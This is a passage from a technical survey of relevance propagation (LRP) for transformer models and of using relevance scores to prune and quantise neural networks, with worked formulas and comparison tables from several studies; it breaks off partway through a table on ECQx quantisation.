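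Figures per class do not carry over directly to language models, which have no small set of classes to sample from. A reference sample there is a text, and each unit receives relevance at every token, the word or word fragment that the model processes as one item. A thousand tokens from one text are not a thousand independent samples, since they share a topic and a style. If the scores of a unit at two tokens of the same text have a correlation of $r$, then $m$ tokens from that text are worth

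$$\frac{m}{1 + (m - 1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, this is about ten. Ten such texts contain 10,000 tokens but are worth only about a hundred, whereas 100 texts of 100 tokens each would be worth over 900. For the same amount of computing, many short texts should give a more reliable ranking than a few long ones, provided that short texts are enough to bring out the behaviour the user wants to keep.

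## 2022 to 2025: rules for transformers

The propagation rules for image classifiers assume that a unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. Transformers also multiply activations by one another and divide them by quantities that depend on the input. Both operations break conservation, and researchers have proposed several fixes since 2022.

### What a transformer computes

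A language model turns each token of a text into a vector, called its embedding. Each layer then adds to every token's vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and it works like the skip connections of a ResNet.

Two kinds of component add to the stream. Feed-forward blocks process one token at a time and resemble ordinary fully connected layers. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes three vectors from each token's vector, called the query, the key and the value. Multiplying the query of token $j$ by the key of token $i$ gives a score $q_{ij}$. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values $v_i$:

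$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{q_{kj}}}, \qquad y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} v_i$$

For example, scores of 1.39 and 0 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the two values are the single numbers 5 and 1, the output is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2.

Normalisation layers keep the vectors at a steady size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, the variant in Llama models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Unlike batch normalisation, both compute a new divisor for each input, so it can't be merged into the neighbouring weights.

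### Where conservation fails

Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. In the product 2 × 3 = 6, the gradient with respect to the first factor is 3, and multiplying it by that factor gives a relevance of 6. The second factor also gets 3 × 2 = 6, so the total is 12, twice the output. Applying the basic rule to each factor in turn, while treating the other as a fixed weight, also doubles the relevance.

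Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out the error for a whole attention head under gradient times input. If the scores and token vectors average zero under the attention weights, the inputs receive

$$\sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

instead of $\sum_j R(y_j)$ alone. The covariance is zero only if a token's score has no linear relation to its vector. Because the head computes the scores from those vectors, the extra term will rarely vanish.

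Normalisation has the opposite effect. For LayerNorm, the relevance that reaches the inputs is

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the relevance remains. The reason is that doubling all the inputs leaves the normalised vector practically unchanged, and the sum of gradient times input measures exactly how the output responds to such a common rescaling.

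Suppose RMSNorm receives the vector (3, 4) and the network's output is the first normalised entry, 3/3.54 = 0.85. Gradient times input gives the two entries scores of 0.54 and −0.54, which sum to zero. The second entry's score is negative because raising that entry increases the divisor and so lowers the output.

### Freezing the attention weights

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants during the backward pass. An attention head then becomes a linear layer with weights $p_{ij}$, and the basic rule applies:

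$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i p_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k p_{kj}} R(y_j)$$

Their formula leaves out the value weights, which they handle as a separate linear layer. In the attention example, the relevance of 4.2 splits into 4 and 0.2. In the RMSNorm example, the first entry gets 0.85 and the second gets zero. A programmer only has to stop the software from computing gradients through the frozen quantities and can then run gradient times input as usual. On short film reviews, this was faster than the unmodified gradient (0.012 seconds per sentence, compared with 0.017) because there is less to compute.

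The drawback is that the method shows what a head copied but not why it attended there. When a model answers "In what country is Normandy located?", the word "country" may help a head find "France" in the text. If the word acts only through the head's query, it receives no relevance from that head. The queries and keys receive none either, so one can't use these scores to rank the query and key weights for pruning. Freezing the divisor similarly hides the second entry's influence in the RMSNorm example.

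Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the network's output on film reviews and on handwritten digits, which they converted into graphs of image patches. Their method came close to conservation, with small deviations they attributed to biases. With gradient times input, the sums for the digits were almost anticorrelated with the output.

They also tested the order of the scores on nine datasets. For text, they replaced every token with a placeholder for unknown words, restored the tokens from most to least relevant, and recorded the probability of the correct class. The table gives the area under the resulting probability curve for six of the datasets. A larger area is better.

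| Dataset | Random order | Gradient times input | Attention frozen | Normalisation frozen | Both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.664 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate | 0.640 | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| BACE (molecules) | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
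| MNIST (digits) | 0.324 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

Freezing both attention and normalisation gave the best result on all nine datasets, but most of the gain came from freezing normalisation. Freezing attention alone made the result slightly worse on IMDB and BACE, and adding it to frozen normalisation raised the score by at most 0.015. The experiments therefore support the normalisation rule much more strongly than the attention rule.

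The original method also used the plain gradient in the feed-forward blocks. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks. The plain gradient can give relevance the wrong sign with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use. At an input of −1, GELU outputs −0.16 but has a slope of −0.08, so gradient times input gives +0.08. Later versions pass the relevance through such functions unchanged. Comparisons that run the early code may therefore understate how well freezing can work.

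### AttnLRP and the product rule

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance through the attention weights as well. Their rule for a product divides the relevance equally among the factors. The three approaches treat 2 × 3 = 6 as follows, with 2 as the attention weight and 3 as the value:

| Approach | Weight, 2 | Value, 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule for both factors | 6 | 6 | 12 |
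| Frozen attention | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| AttnLRP | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all orders of introducing the factors. With a baseline of zero, the product stays at zero until the second factor is introduced. Each factor is second in half of the orders, so each gets half the product, or 3.

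The result depends on that baseline. If both factors start at 1, the product rises from 1 to 6, and the same calculation gives 2 to the first factor and 3 to the second. Zero is also an awkward baseline for an attention weight, because the weights add up to 1, so a weight can't fall to zero without others rising. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but it isn't mathematically necessary.

For a full attention head, AttnLRP divides an output's relevance among the terms $p_{ij}v_i$ in proportion to their size, then splits each share equally between the weight $p_{ij}$ and the value $v_i$. In the earlier example, the two terms get 4 and 0.2, so the first weight and value get 2 each, and the second weight and value get 0.1 each.

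The relevance of the weights then goes back through the softmax to the scores. Writing $s_i$ for the softmax outputs and $R_i^{\text{out}}$ for their relevance, the rule is

$$R_i = q_i\left(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_k R_k^{\text{out}}\right)$$

This is again gradient times input. The first score gets 1.39 × (2 − 0.8 × 2.1) = 0.44, and the second gets nothing because it is zero. The remaining 1.66 is assigned to a bias. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that a softmax produces equal positive weights even when all scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores.

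Earlier variants of LRP passed all the relevance to the scores, which can assign relevance to a score of exactly zero. The next step back divides by that score, so the relevance values become extremely large. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on a question about Mount Everest, the relevance values reached magnitudes of up to $10^{15}$, compared with at most 4 under AttnLRP.

The softmax rule can change the relevance of the scores even when the attention weights stay the same. For example, adding 1 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged but changes the relevance from 0.44 and 0 to 0.76 and −0.32. Gairola and colleagues showed the same problem in the final layer of a classifier by adding a constant to every logit.

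AttnLRP also passes relevance unchanged through the division in normalisation. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from a Taylor expansion around zero. It produces the same scores as Ali and colleagues' shortcut, but the derivation gives that shortcut a theoretical interpretation.

The halving also compounds over layers. Relevance that passes back through the values of ten successive attention layers shrinks to about a thousandth of what it would be with frozen attention. Some relevance bypasses these layers through the residual stream and avoids this shrinkage, but information that reached the output through many attention layers may receive too little relevance.

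The relevance each factor gets also depends on how the factors are grouped. If a network computes 1 × 2 × 3 as (1 × 2) × 3, the last factor gets 3 and the others get 1.5 each. If it computes 1 × (2 × 3), the first factor gets 3 instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns in general terms that custom LRP rules can break implementation invariance, and the product rule is a clear example.

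### What the AttnLRP experiments measured

Achtibat and colleagues removed parts of the input, either most relevant first or least relevant first, and measured the area between the two resulting logit curves. A random ranking scores about zero. They used 3,200 ImageNet pictures for a vision transformer and 4,000 texts per task for Llama 2. They removed a token by setting its embedding to zero, which would not have occurred in training.

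For the question-answering dataset SQuAD v2, they instead checked how often the most relevant token was in the passage containing the answer. The figures in brackets are the overlap between that passage and all tokens with positive relevance, calculated as intersection divided by union.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Llama 2 7B, IMDB | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
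|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| Frozen attention, ε rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| Frozen attention, γ rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
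| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

AtMan is a perturbation method that suppresses attention to one token at a time. In a test on Mixtral, it marked the answer passages more precisely than AttnLRP, scoring 0.83 to AttnLRP's 0.72. The test assumes that the model relies only on the passage containing the answer, which Achtibat and colleagues concede is not quite true. The model also has to process the question, so relevance outside the passage isn't necessarily an error.

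On the vision transformer, nearly all the improvement over the original frozen-attention method came from the γ rule in the linear and convolutional layers. This rule raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, and the new attention rules added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters. They found that language models did not need the γ rule because the heatmaps for these models showed little visible noise.

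The new rules matter more in the language models, partly because these models also contain products outside the attention heads. In Llama 2, each feed-forward block multiplies two vectors, one of which acts as a gate. Mixtral also has a router, which uses a softmax to weight the outputs of several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. Achtibat and colleagues replaced frozen factors with AttnLRP's rules one kind of layer at a time. On Mixtral, accuracy at finding the answer rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the attention rules, to 0.78 when they added the gate rule, and to 0.96 when they added the router rule. More than half of the gain came from outside the attention heads. Ali and colleagues had not covered gates or routers, so Achtibat and colleagues had to decide how the older method would treat them.

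AttnLRP also scores hidden neurons. When Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", AttnLRP identified a neuron that responds to texts about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, and the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that the second neuron can steer the output, but because they changed both neurons at once, it doesn't show how much the first had contributed to "Arctic".

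### Cost compared with perturbation

A perturbation method that alters one token at a time needs 4,096 forward passes for a text of 4,096 tokens, while AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from many altered inputs, used 2,000 samples per picture and scored 4.71 on ViT-B-16, well below AttnLRP. Achtibat and colleagues left it out of the language-model tests because it would have taken too much computation.

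Perturbation needs less memory, however, because the software can discard each layer's activations as it goes. AttnLRP has to store them for the backward pass. A technique called checkpointing stores only some of them and recomputes the rest in a second forward pass, so memory grows with the square root of the number of layers. Even so, a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors could run the perturbation methods, but not AttnLRP, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a full-length text.

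Achtibat and colleagues name further limits. In vision transformers, users have to tune γ, which takes a lot of computation, and the resulting values may differ between models. The effect of low-precision numbers on the scores is unknown, although their experiments used 16-bit arithmetic and stored Mixtral's weights in 4 bits. They did not test explanations of output probabilities, because AttnLRP starts from the logit. When a softmax is nearly certain, its gradient is close to zero, so its bias would absorb almost all the relevance.

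### Relevance for position

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need a position encoding. Some models add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Llama models use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the attention score reflects the distance between two tokens. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods lose the relevance belonging to these encodings.

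For a learned position encoding, the ε rule divides the relevance between content and position. If an entry of the token embedding is 3, the position encoding adds 1, and their sum has a relevance of 8, the content gets 6 and the position gets 2. For rotary encoding, the rotation in each layer counts as another input and gets the average of the relevance at the rotated query and key. A token's final score is the sum of its positive content relevance and its positive position relevance from all layers.

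In three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer with learned position encodings, position received between 9% and 22% of the relevance. Bakish and colleagues conclude that leaving out this share violates conservation, which is true if one counts only the token's content as input. Ali and colleagues had measured conservation on the sum of content and position, which includes all the relevance. The new method divides that sum more finely, and for rotary encoding it adds scores that earlier methods did not compute.

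Its own final scores don't conserve relevance either, because they discard the negative parts. When Bakish and colleagues stopped collecting positive relevance separately in each layer, their method did worse than AttnLRP on three of four measures for Llama 2. The gain may therefore come as much from how they add up the scores as from attributing relevance to position.

The table compares the methods when tokens are added back to an empty text in order of relevance. A good method has a high activation score and a low error, which measures how far the model's output is from its output on the full text.

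| Model and task | Activation: AttnLRP | Activation: position only | Activation: combined | Error: AttnLRP | Error: position only | Error: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
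| Llama 3 8B, next token | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |

The improvements are mostly small. On TinyLlama, the combined method reduced the error by 39%. The 51% reduction that Bakish and colleagues report for their method came from the position-only version. In a second test, which removed the least relevant tokens first, the combined method had a slightly higher error on TinyLlama than AttnLRP (4.08 compared with 4.03).

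The results for DeiT are also mixed. When the researchers masked the least relevant parts of a picture first, the new method preserved the prediction better in all three models, by 4 points on average. When they masked the most relevant parts first, AttnLRP did better in three of six comparisons. The new method's heatmaps matched the outlines of objects slightly better, raising the overlap from 50.1% to 51.4% in the largest model.

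The rule for ALiBi, another position encoding, looks fragile. ALiBi changes each attention score according to the distance between two tokens, and the rule divides the resulting relevance between their position numbers. For neighbouring tokens at positions 100 and 99, the denominator is 1, so the published formula gives them 100 and 99 times the relevance being divided. With the minus sign that a subtraction requires, the shares would be 100 and −99. These add up to 1, but they have the old problem that a small denominator makes the shares very large. The experiments cover only learned and rotary encodings. Bakish and colleagues also say that they did not re-examine the existing rules for the rest of the transformer.

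### Two approaches still in use

Papers from 2026 still treat attention in different ways. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, a 2026 method for vision transformers that freezes the attention weights and normalisation, as Ali and colleagues did. By contrast, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules to models that process both pictures and text.

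Both approaches are becoming easier to apply. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which studies models that forecast time series, computes AttnLRP as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, so standard software can calculate it in one backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies propagation rules to the graph of elementary operations that such software records during the forward pass. A programmer then needs a rule for each kind of operation rather than for each new architecture, though someone still has to decide how to divide relevance at a multiplication.

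## 2021 to 2025: fitting relevance scores to pruning, quantisation and training

Yeom and colleagues pruned with the rule α = 1, β = 0, which LRP's developers valued for its smooth heatmaps. The best rule for heatmaps may not be the best for pruning, because a heatmap has to be readable pixel by pixel, while pruning only requires the filters to be in the right order. Yeom and colleagues left this question open, and later researchers answered it by tuning the rules for pruning performance.

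### Searching for a rule with pruning as the goal

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues divided each network into four groups of layers: the first quarter of the hidden layers, the last quarter, those in between, and the fully connected layers at the output. They searched over propagation rules for each group (ε, γ or αβ) and over whether to rank by signed relevance or its absolute value. For transformers, they also searched over how to handle the softmax, either by freezing the attention weights or by using AttnLRP's rules.

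With four candidate rules, this gives 4⁴ × 2 = 512 combinations before counting the softmax. To save time, they began with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which settings are worth trying next. This ruled out between half and nine tenths of the combinations, and they tested the rest one by one.

They judged each combination by the average accuracy over 20 pruning rates, from 0 to 95%:

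$$A = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{i=0}^{19} \text{accuracy with } 5i\,\% \text{ of the parts removed}$$

They ranked the parts once, deleted them in that order and did no fine-tuning. The task was to distinguish three ImageNet classes, with 20 random seeds. The table gives $A$ and, in brackets, the largest share of parts they could remove while keeping 95% of the original accuracy. These shares are accurate to about three percentage points.

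| Network and parts removed | Random order | Integrated gradients | α = 1, β = 0 | "Faithful" rules | Tuned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 0.40 (6%) | 0.43 (7%) | 0.58 (21%) | 0.58 (23%) | 0.61 (26%) |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation, filters | 0.35 (5%) | 0.50 (16%) | 0.53 (17%) | 0.57 (23%) | 0.61 (28%) |
| ResNet-18, filters | 0.37 (5%) | 0.53 (20%) | 0.57 (18%) | 0.68 (40%) | 0.69 (41%) |
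| ResNet-50, filters | 0.37 (5%) | 0.47 (15%) | 0.67 (27%) | 0.71 (45%) | 0.72 (45%) |
| ViT-B-16, linear layers | 0.59 (26%) | 0.70 (33%) | 0.77 (48%) | 0.75 (51%) | 0.87 (57%) |
| ViT-B-16, attention heads | 0.76 (47%) | 0.75 (39%) | 0.74 (44%) | 0.78 (51%) | 0.85 (66%) |

The tuned rules beat α = 1, β = 0 in every row. On the two ResNets, they raised the share of removable filters from 18% to 41% and from 27% to 45%. The column for α = 1, β = 0 uses Yeom and colleagues' rule without re-ranking the filters after every step, as their procedure does, so it shows the effect of the rule alone.

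These shares apply to networks that have to recognise only three classes. When ResNet-18 and the VGG-16 with batch normalisation had to recognise all 1,000, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues could remove only a few per cent of the filters before accuracy fell noticeably. Even with 1,000 classes, the vision transformer tolerated the loss of up to 20% of its heads or neurons.

### The simplest rule wins in convolutional networks

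For three of the four convolutional networks, the search selected the ε rule in every layer, with ε = 10⁻⁶. For ResNet-18, it selected the same rule everywhere except in the fully connected layer, where α = 2, β = 1 did slightly better. Using the ε rule throughout gave an average $A$ of 0.656 over the four networks, compared with 0.657 for the individually tuned settings, so a user with a new convolutional network can evidently skip the search.

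Because ε is so small, this is practically the activation times the gradient of the logit, so the rules that LRP's developers added to improve on that product made the pruning worse. Ordinary gradient software should therefore produce nearly the same ranking without an LRP package.

The ε rule succeeds here even though it produces noisy heatmaps in deep networks. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues suggest that this is because hidden layers have less noise than the input, and summing relevance over a whole feature map cancels much of the noise that remains. Suppose a filter has 196 positions, each with a true relevance of 1 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. At any one position the noise hides the signal. The sum has a signal of 196 and noise with a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{196} = 70$, which averaging over thirty pictures reduces to about 13. A heatmap doesn't benefit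 from this summing because it shows each pixel separately.

The table's results for convolutional networks are weaker evidence about heatmap rules than they appear. The paper describes its "faithful" setting as using α = 1, β = 0 in the fully connected layers and the ε rule in all others. The combination usually recommended for heatmaps is nearly the opposite, with the basic or ε rule near the output and rules that favour positive contributions in the layers below. On the ResNets, the "faithful" setting differs from using ε throughout only in the single fully connected layer, so the two would be expected to do about equally well, as they did.

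### A different answer for the vision transformer

The transformer is a better test because its heatmap setting was actually intended for heatmaps. This setting uses the γ rule in the convolutional and most linear layers, the ε rule in the linear layers around attention, and a positive-only version of AttnLRP's softmax rule. For pruning, it scored 0.75 on the linear layers and 0.78 on the attention heads, while the plain ε rule scored 0.83 and 0.85.

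Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues also tested how well their best pruning rules explain predictions. They made heatmaps with these rules and altered about 1,000 ImageNet pictures in 100 steps to see how well the heatmaps predicted the effect on the output. The pruning rules gave noisier heatmaps and did worse in this test than the heatmap rules. For this network, the best rule for explaining a prediction is not the best for pruning, so neither test can replace the other.

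Compared with using ε throughout, tuning raised the removable share from 49% to 57% for the linear layers, but only from 64% to 66% for the heads. (An appendix table swaps the tuned figures of 57% and 66%, but the order used here fits the other results better.) The best settings also look arbitrary. For the heads, they were the ε rule in the lower and middle layers, α = 1, β = 0 in the upper layers and α = 2, β = 1 in the classifier. For the linear layers, they were a different mixture, with frozen attention. Small differences between many candidates can arise by chance, so these settings may not carry over to another transformer.

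Pruning heads by the rule α = 1, β = 0 did slightly worse than pruning them in random order. Heatmaps of the pruned network were consistent with this in an example with two breeds of corgi. Under the tuned rules, features of a neighbouring cat and the background disappeared before those of the dog, whereas under α = 1, β = 0 the heatmap changed even earlier than under random pruning.

### Removing the parts closest to zero

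All the best settings ranked parts of the network by the absolute value of their relevance. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues found that one can prune furthest by computing both positive and negative relevance and first removing the parts whose relevance is near zero. This agrees with what Molchanov and colleagues had found for changes in the loss.

On VGG-16, changing this choice altered the result by 0.120, while changing the propagation rule in one group of layers altered it by at most 0.075. Part of the weakness of α = 1, β = 0 may have the same cause, because that rule can't distinguish a part that strongly opposes a class from one that does nothing.

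For filters, the published formula averages relevance over the reference samples before taking the absolute value. A filter that responds to wheels might have a relevance of +3 on pictures of cars and −3 on pictures of sledges. Its average is zero, so it would be among the first filters pruned, although it affects both classes. Taking the absolute value for each picture before averaging would avoid this cancellation but make the score noisier.

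### When one loss leads to the next

Removing some filters changes the importance of the others, and better rules don't solve this problem. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An Accuracy-Aware Extension to LRP-Based Pruning for CNNs*, describe how it can turn a small loss of accuracy into a collapse. If pruning weakens the signal for one class, that class's logit falls and less relevance flows back from it. The filters that matter for the class then drop in the ranking, the next pruning step removes some of them, and the logit falls further.

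For example, suppose two classes each have a logit of 10. Filter A holds 3% of the relevance for the first class and filter B holds 5% for the second, so they score 0.3 and 0.5. If a pruning step lowers the second logit to 4, B's score drops to 0.2. B now ranks below A, although it still holds 5% of the relevance for its class.

This account assumes that relevance starts at the logit. Yeom and colleagues started it at 1 for every picture, which would make the scores 0.03 and 0.05 and keep B ahead. Yasui and colleagues don't test this simpler remedy. Instead, they add two checks based on accuracy, for users who have a pretrained network but too few pictures to retrain it.

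After each pruning step, their method measures the accuracy $A_c$ of every class on the reference pictures and combines the values in a harmonic mean:

$$A = \frac{|C|}{\sum_{c} 1/A_c}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of classes. Two classes at 0.9 give 0.9, while accuracies of 1.0 and 0.8 give 0.89. If either class falls to zero, so does $A$. An ordinary average would still be 0.5 when the network assigns every picture to the same class.

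Each step initially removes 5% of all filters. If $A$ falls, the first check undoes the step and tries again with half as many. If $A$ falls even when the step is one filter, the second check tries removing the lowest-ranked filters one at a time, up to ten of them. If every removal lowers $A$, it removes the filter whose loss leaves $A$ highest. The second check is a small version of the oracle that Molchanov and colleagues described, with relevance used only to choose the candidates.

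Yasui and colleagues tested the method on pairs of ImageNet classes, with 30 reference pictures per class, five repetitions and no fine-tuning. The table gives the average accuracy over pruning rates up to 95%.

| Network | Weight magnitude | LRP, ranked once | LRP, ranked again after each step | LRP, ranked again, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.429 | 0.719 | 0.749 | 0.864 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 0.394 | 0.698 | 0.752 | 0.839 |
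| ResNet-18 | 0.439 | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.362 | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.870 |

The checks improved the result on all four networks. Yasui and colleagues report a 15% gain for VGG-16, which is relative to the previous 0.749 and equals 11.5 percentage points. Ranking again without the checks helped both versions of VGG-16 but slightly hurt both ResNets, so updating the scores isn't always enough to correct them.

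The improvement was largest for the weaker class. In two runs on VGG-16, the accuracy of whichever class was doing worse averaged 0.79 and 0.83 with the checks, compared with 0.49 and 0.40 for LRP that only re-ranked. Without checks, accuracy on one class collapsed and the network gave every image the same label. The order of the four methods was the same on chest X-rays, where a VGG-16 had to distinguish pneumonia from healthy lungs.

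Yasui and colleagues then applied the same checks to weight magnitude on VGG-16. Its score rose from 0.429 to 0.812, higher than LRP without checks, and LRP's lead over it shrank from 0.32 to 0.05. The user could therefore get most of the benefit of a good criterion by measuring accuracy during pruning and undoing harmful steps.

The checks can miss small losses when there are few pictures. With 30 per class, accuracy changes in steps of 3.3 percentage points, so pruning can remove a filter that matters for one picture in a hundred without triggering the checks. Using more pictures makes losses easier to detect but leads to more retries and a longer search. Yasui and colleagues consider this acceptable because a user compresses the model only once.

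### Measuring each unit's effect directly

Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, a paper for the British Machine Vision Conference, abandon relevance altogether. Their method cuts a unit's outgoing connections, runs the network on sample pictures and records the relative change in the probability of the correct class:

$$\xi_n = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{x} \frac{p^*_n(x) - p(x)}{p(x)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability before cutting, $p^*_n$ is the probability after cutting unit $n$, and $M$ is the number of images. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a value of −0.25.

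For each class, the method then uses a paired t-test on 128 pictures to check whether the change is significant at the 5% level. A unit with no significant effect on any class is neutral. A unit with a significant effect on at least one class is critical if $\xi_n$ is negative and detrimental if $\xi_n$ is positive. The method works backwards from the output layer and removes neutral and detrimental units as soon as it finds them, so it tests each unit in the network that remains after earlier removals. If the user wants a still smaller network, it removes critical units at the end, in order of $\xi_n$.

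Under this definition, with ten classes and independent tests, a unit with no effect has a 40% chance ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) of appearing significant for at least one class. This mostly makes the method cautious, since it keeps some useless units as critical. Dividing by $p(x)$ can do more harm, because a few badly misclassified pictures could make a useful unit look detrimental. A picture whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05 contributes +4, enough to cancel twenty pictures that each contribute −0.2.

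Bauvin and colleagues compared the method with LRP and other criteria without fine-tuning, using CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 and ten ImageNet classes for the other networks. The table gives, in per cent, the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of parameters removed. The column "effect, ranked once" gives the results for the same score $\xi_n$ without the gradual removal.

| Network | Random order | Weight magnitude | LRP, ranked once | Effect, ranked once | C-SWAP |
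|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 25.0 | 26.0 | 65.6 | 49.5 | 72.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 30.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 42.3 | 80.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.8 | 26.3 | – | 28.7 | 49.4 |
| Vision transformer | 34.2 | 40.1 | 36.9 | 38.5 | 68.1 |

C-SWAP has the highest score in every row, and it removed up to half of ResNet-18's parameters without loss of accuracy. This supports the claim that it can prune more aggressively, but the table doesn't show that measured effects are a better signal than relevance. When both methods rank the units once, LRP scores well above the measured effect on ResNet-18 and close to it on the transformer. On the three networks that both could prune, the measured effect averages 43.4 and LRP 40.2. That lead comes mostly from ResNet-50, where the measured effect's result had a spread of nearly ten points.

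Most of C-SWAP's advantage must therefore come from testing and removing units in turn. A fair comparison would use LRP with repeated ranking or accuracy checks, but Bauvin and colleagues include neither. Gradual removal isn't enough by itself. Another method they tested, adapted from research on how networks perform specific tasks, also removes parts gradually but averaged only 33.6 over the four networks.

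Bauvin and colleagues state that C-SWAP takes no more computation than any ranking by attribution. That is hard to accept for LRP, which scores all units in one backward pass per image. C-SWAP has to test units one by one, which by their own figures takes about 50 minutes for a layer of 2,048 units.

### One network in three studies

All three studies pruned a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without fine-tuning, yet LRP did well in two and worse than chance in the third.

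| Study | Classes | Pruning rate counts | Simple baseline | LRP, ranked once | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues | 3 | filters | 0.37 (random) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Yasui and colleagues | 2 | filters | 0.36 (weight) | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Bauvin and colleagues | 10 | parameters | 0.31 (random) | 0.18 | 0.80 |

Scores can't be compared across rows, because the tasks differ in difficulty and removing half of the filters is not the same as removing half of the parameters. Harder tasks would lower all the scores, but they don't explain why LRP did worse than random removal in the last row.

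One possible reason is how the studies removed the filters. Setting a filter's output to zero simulates pruning but leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Making the network physically smaller requires deleting whole channels. A skip connection adds the outputs of several layers channel by channel, so deleting channel 17 in one of these layers means deleting it in all of them. This may remove a highly relevant filter because it shares a channel number with unimportant ones. Bauvin and colleagues argue that earlier LRP-based pruning, which masked units, did not account for these links.

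Integrated gradients and two other attribution methods also scored between 21 and 23 on this network, below random removal, which suggests a common cause rather than a fault in LRP. But ResNet-18 also has skip connections, and LRP did well on it in the same study. Bauvin and colleagues attribute the poor results to scores that are too specific to single classes. Settling the matter would require pruning the same ResNet-50, with the same set of classes, both by masking and by physical removal.

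### Storing weights at lower precision

Pruning removes weights, while quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Networks normally use 32 bits per weight. With 4 bits, a weight can have only 16 values, called centroids, so quantisation replaces each original weight with one of them.

Becking, Dreyer and colleagues (2021), in *ECQx*, use relevance to decide which centroid a weight moves to. They start from an existing method, ECQ, that minimises

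$$(w - c)^2 - \lambda \log_2 P_c$$

where $w$ is the weight, $c$ the centroid and $P_c$ the share of weights closest to that centroid. The first term keeps the weight near its old value. The second favours popular centroids, because a file can encode frequent values in fewer bits, and λ sets how much this counts. Most weights lie near zero, so the second term turns many of them into exact zeros.

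The new method multiplies the cost of the zero centroid by a factor $r$, which is above 1 for high-relevance weights and below 1 for low-relevance ones. Suppose half of the weights are closest to 0, one in eight is closest to 1, and λ is 0.2.

| Weight | Cost of moving to 1 | Cost of moving to 0 | $r$ | New cost of moving to 0 | Result |
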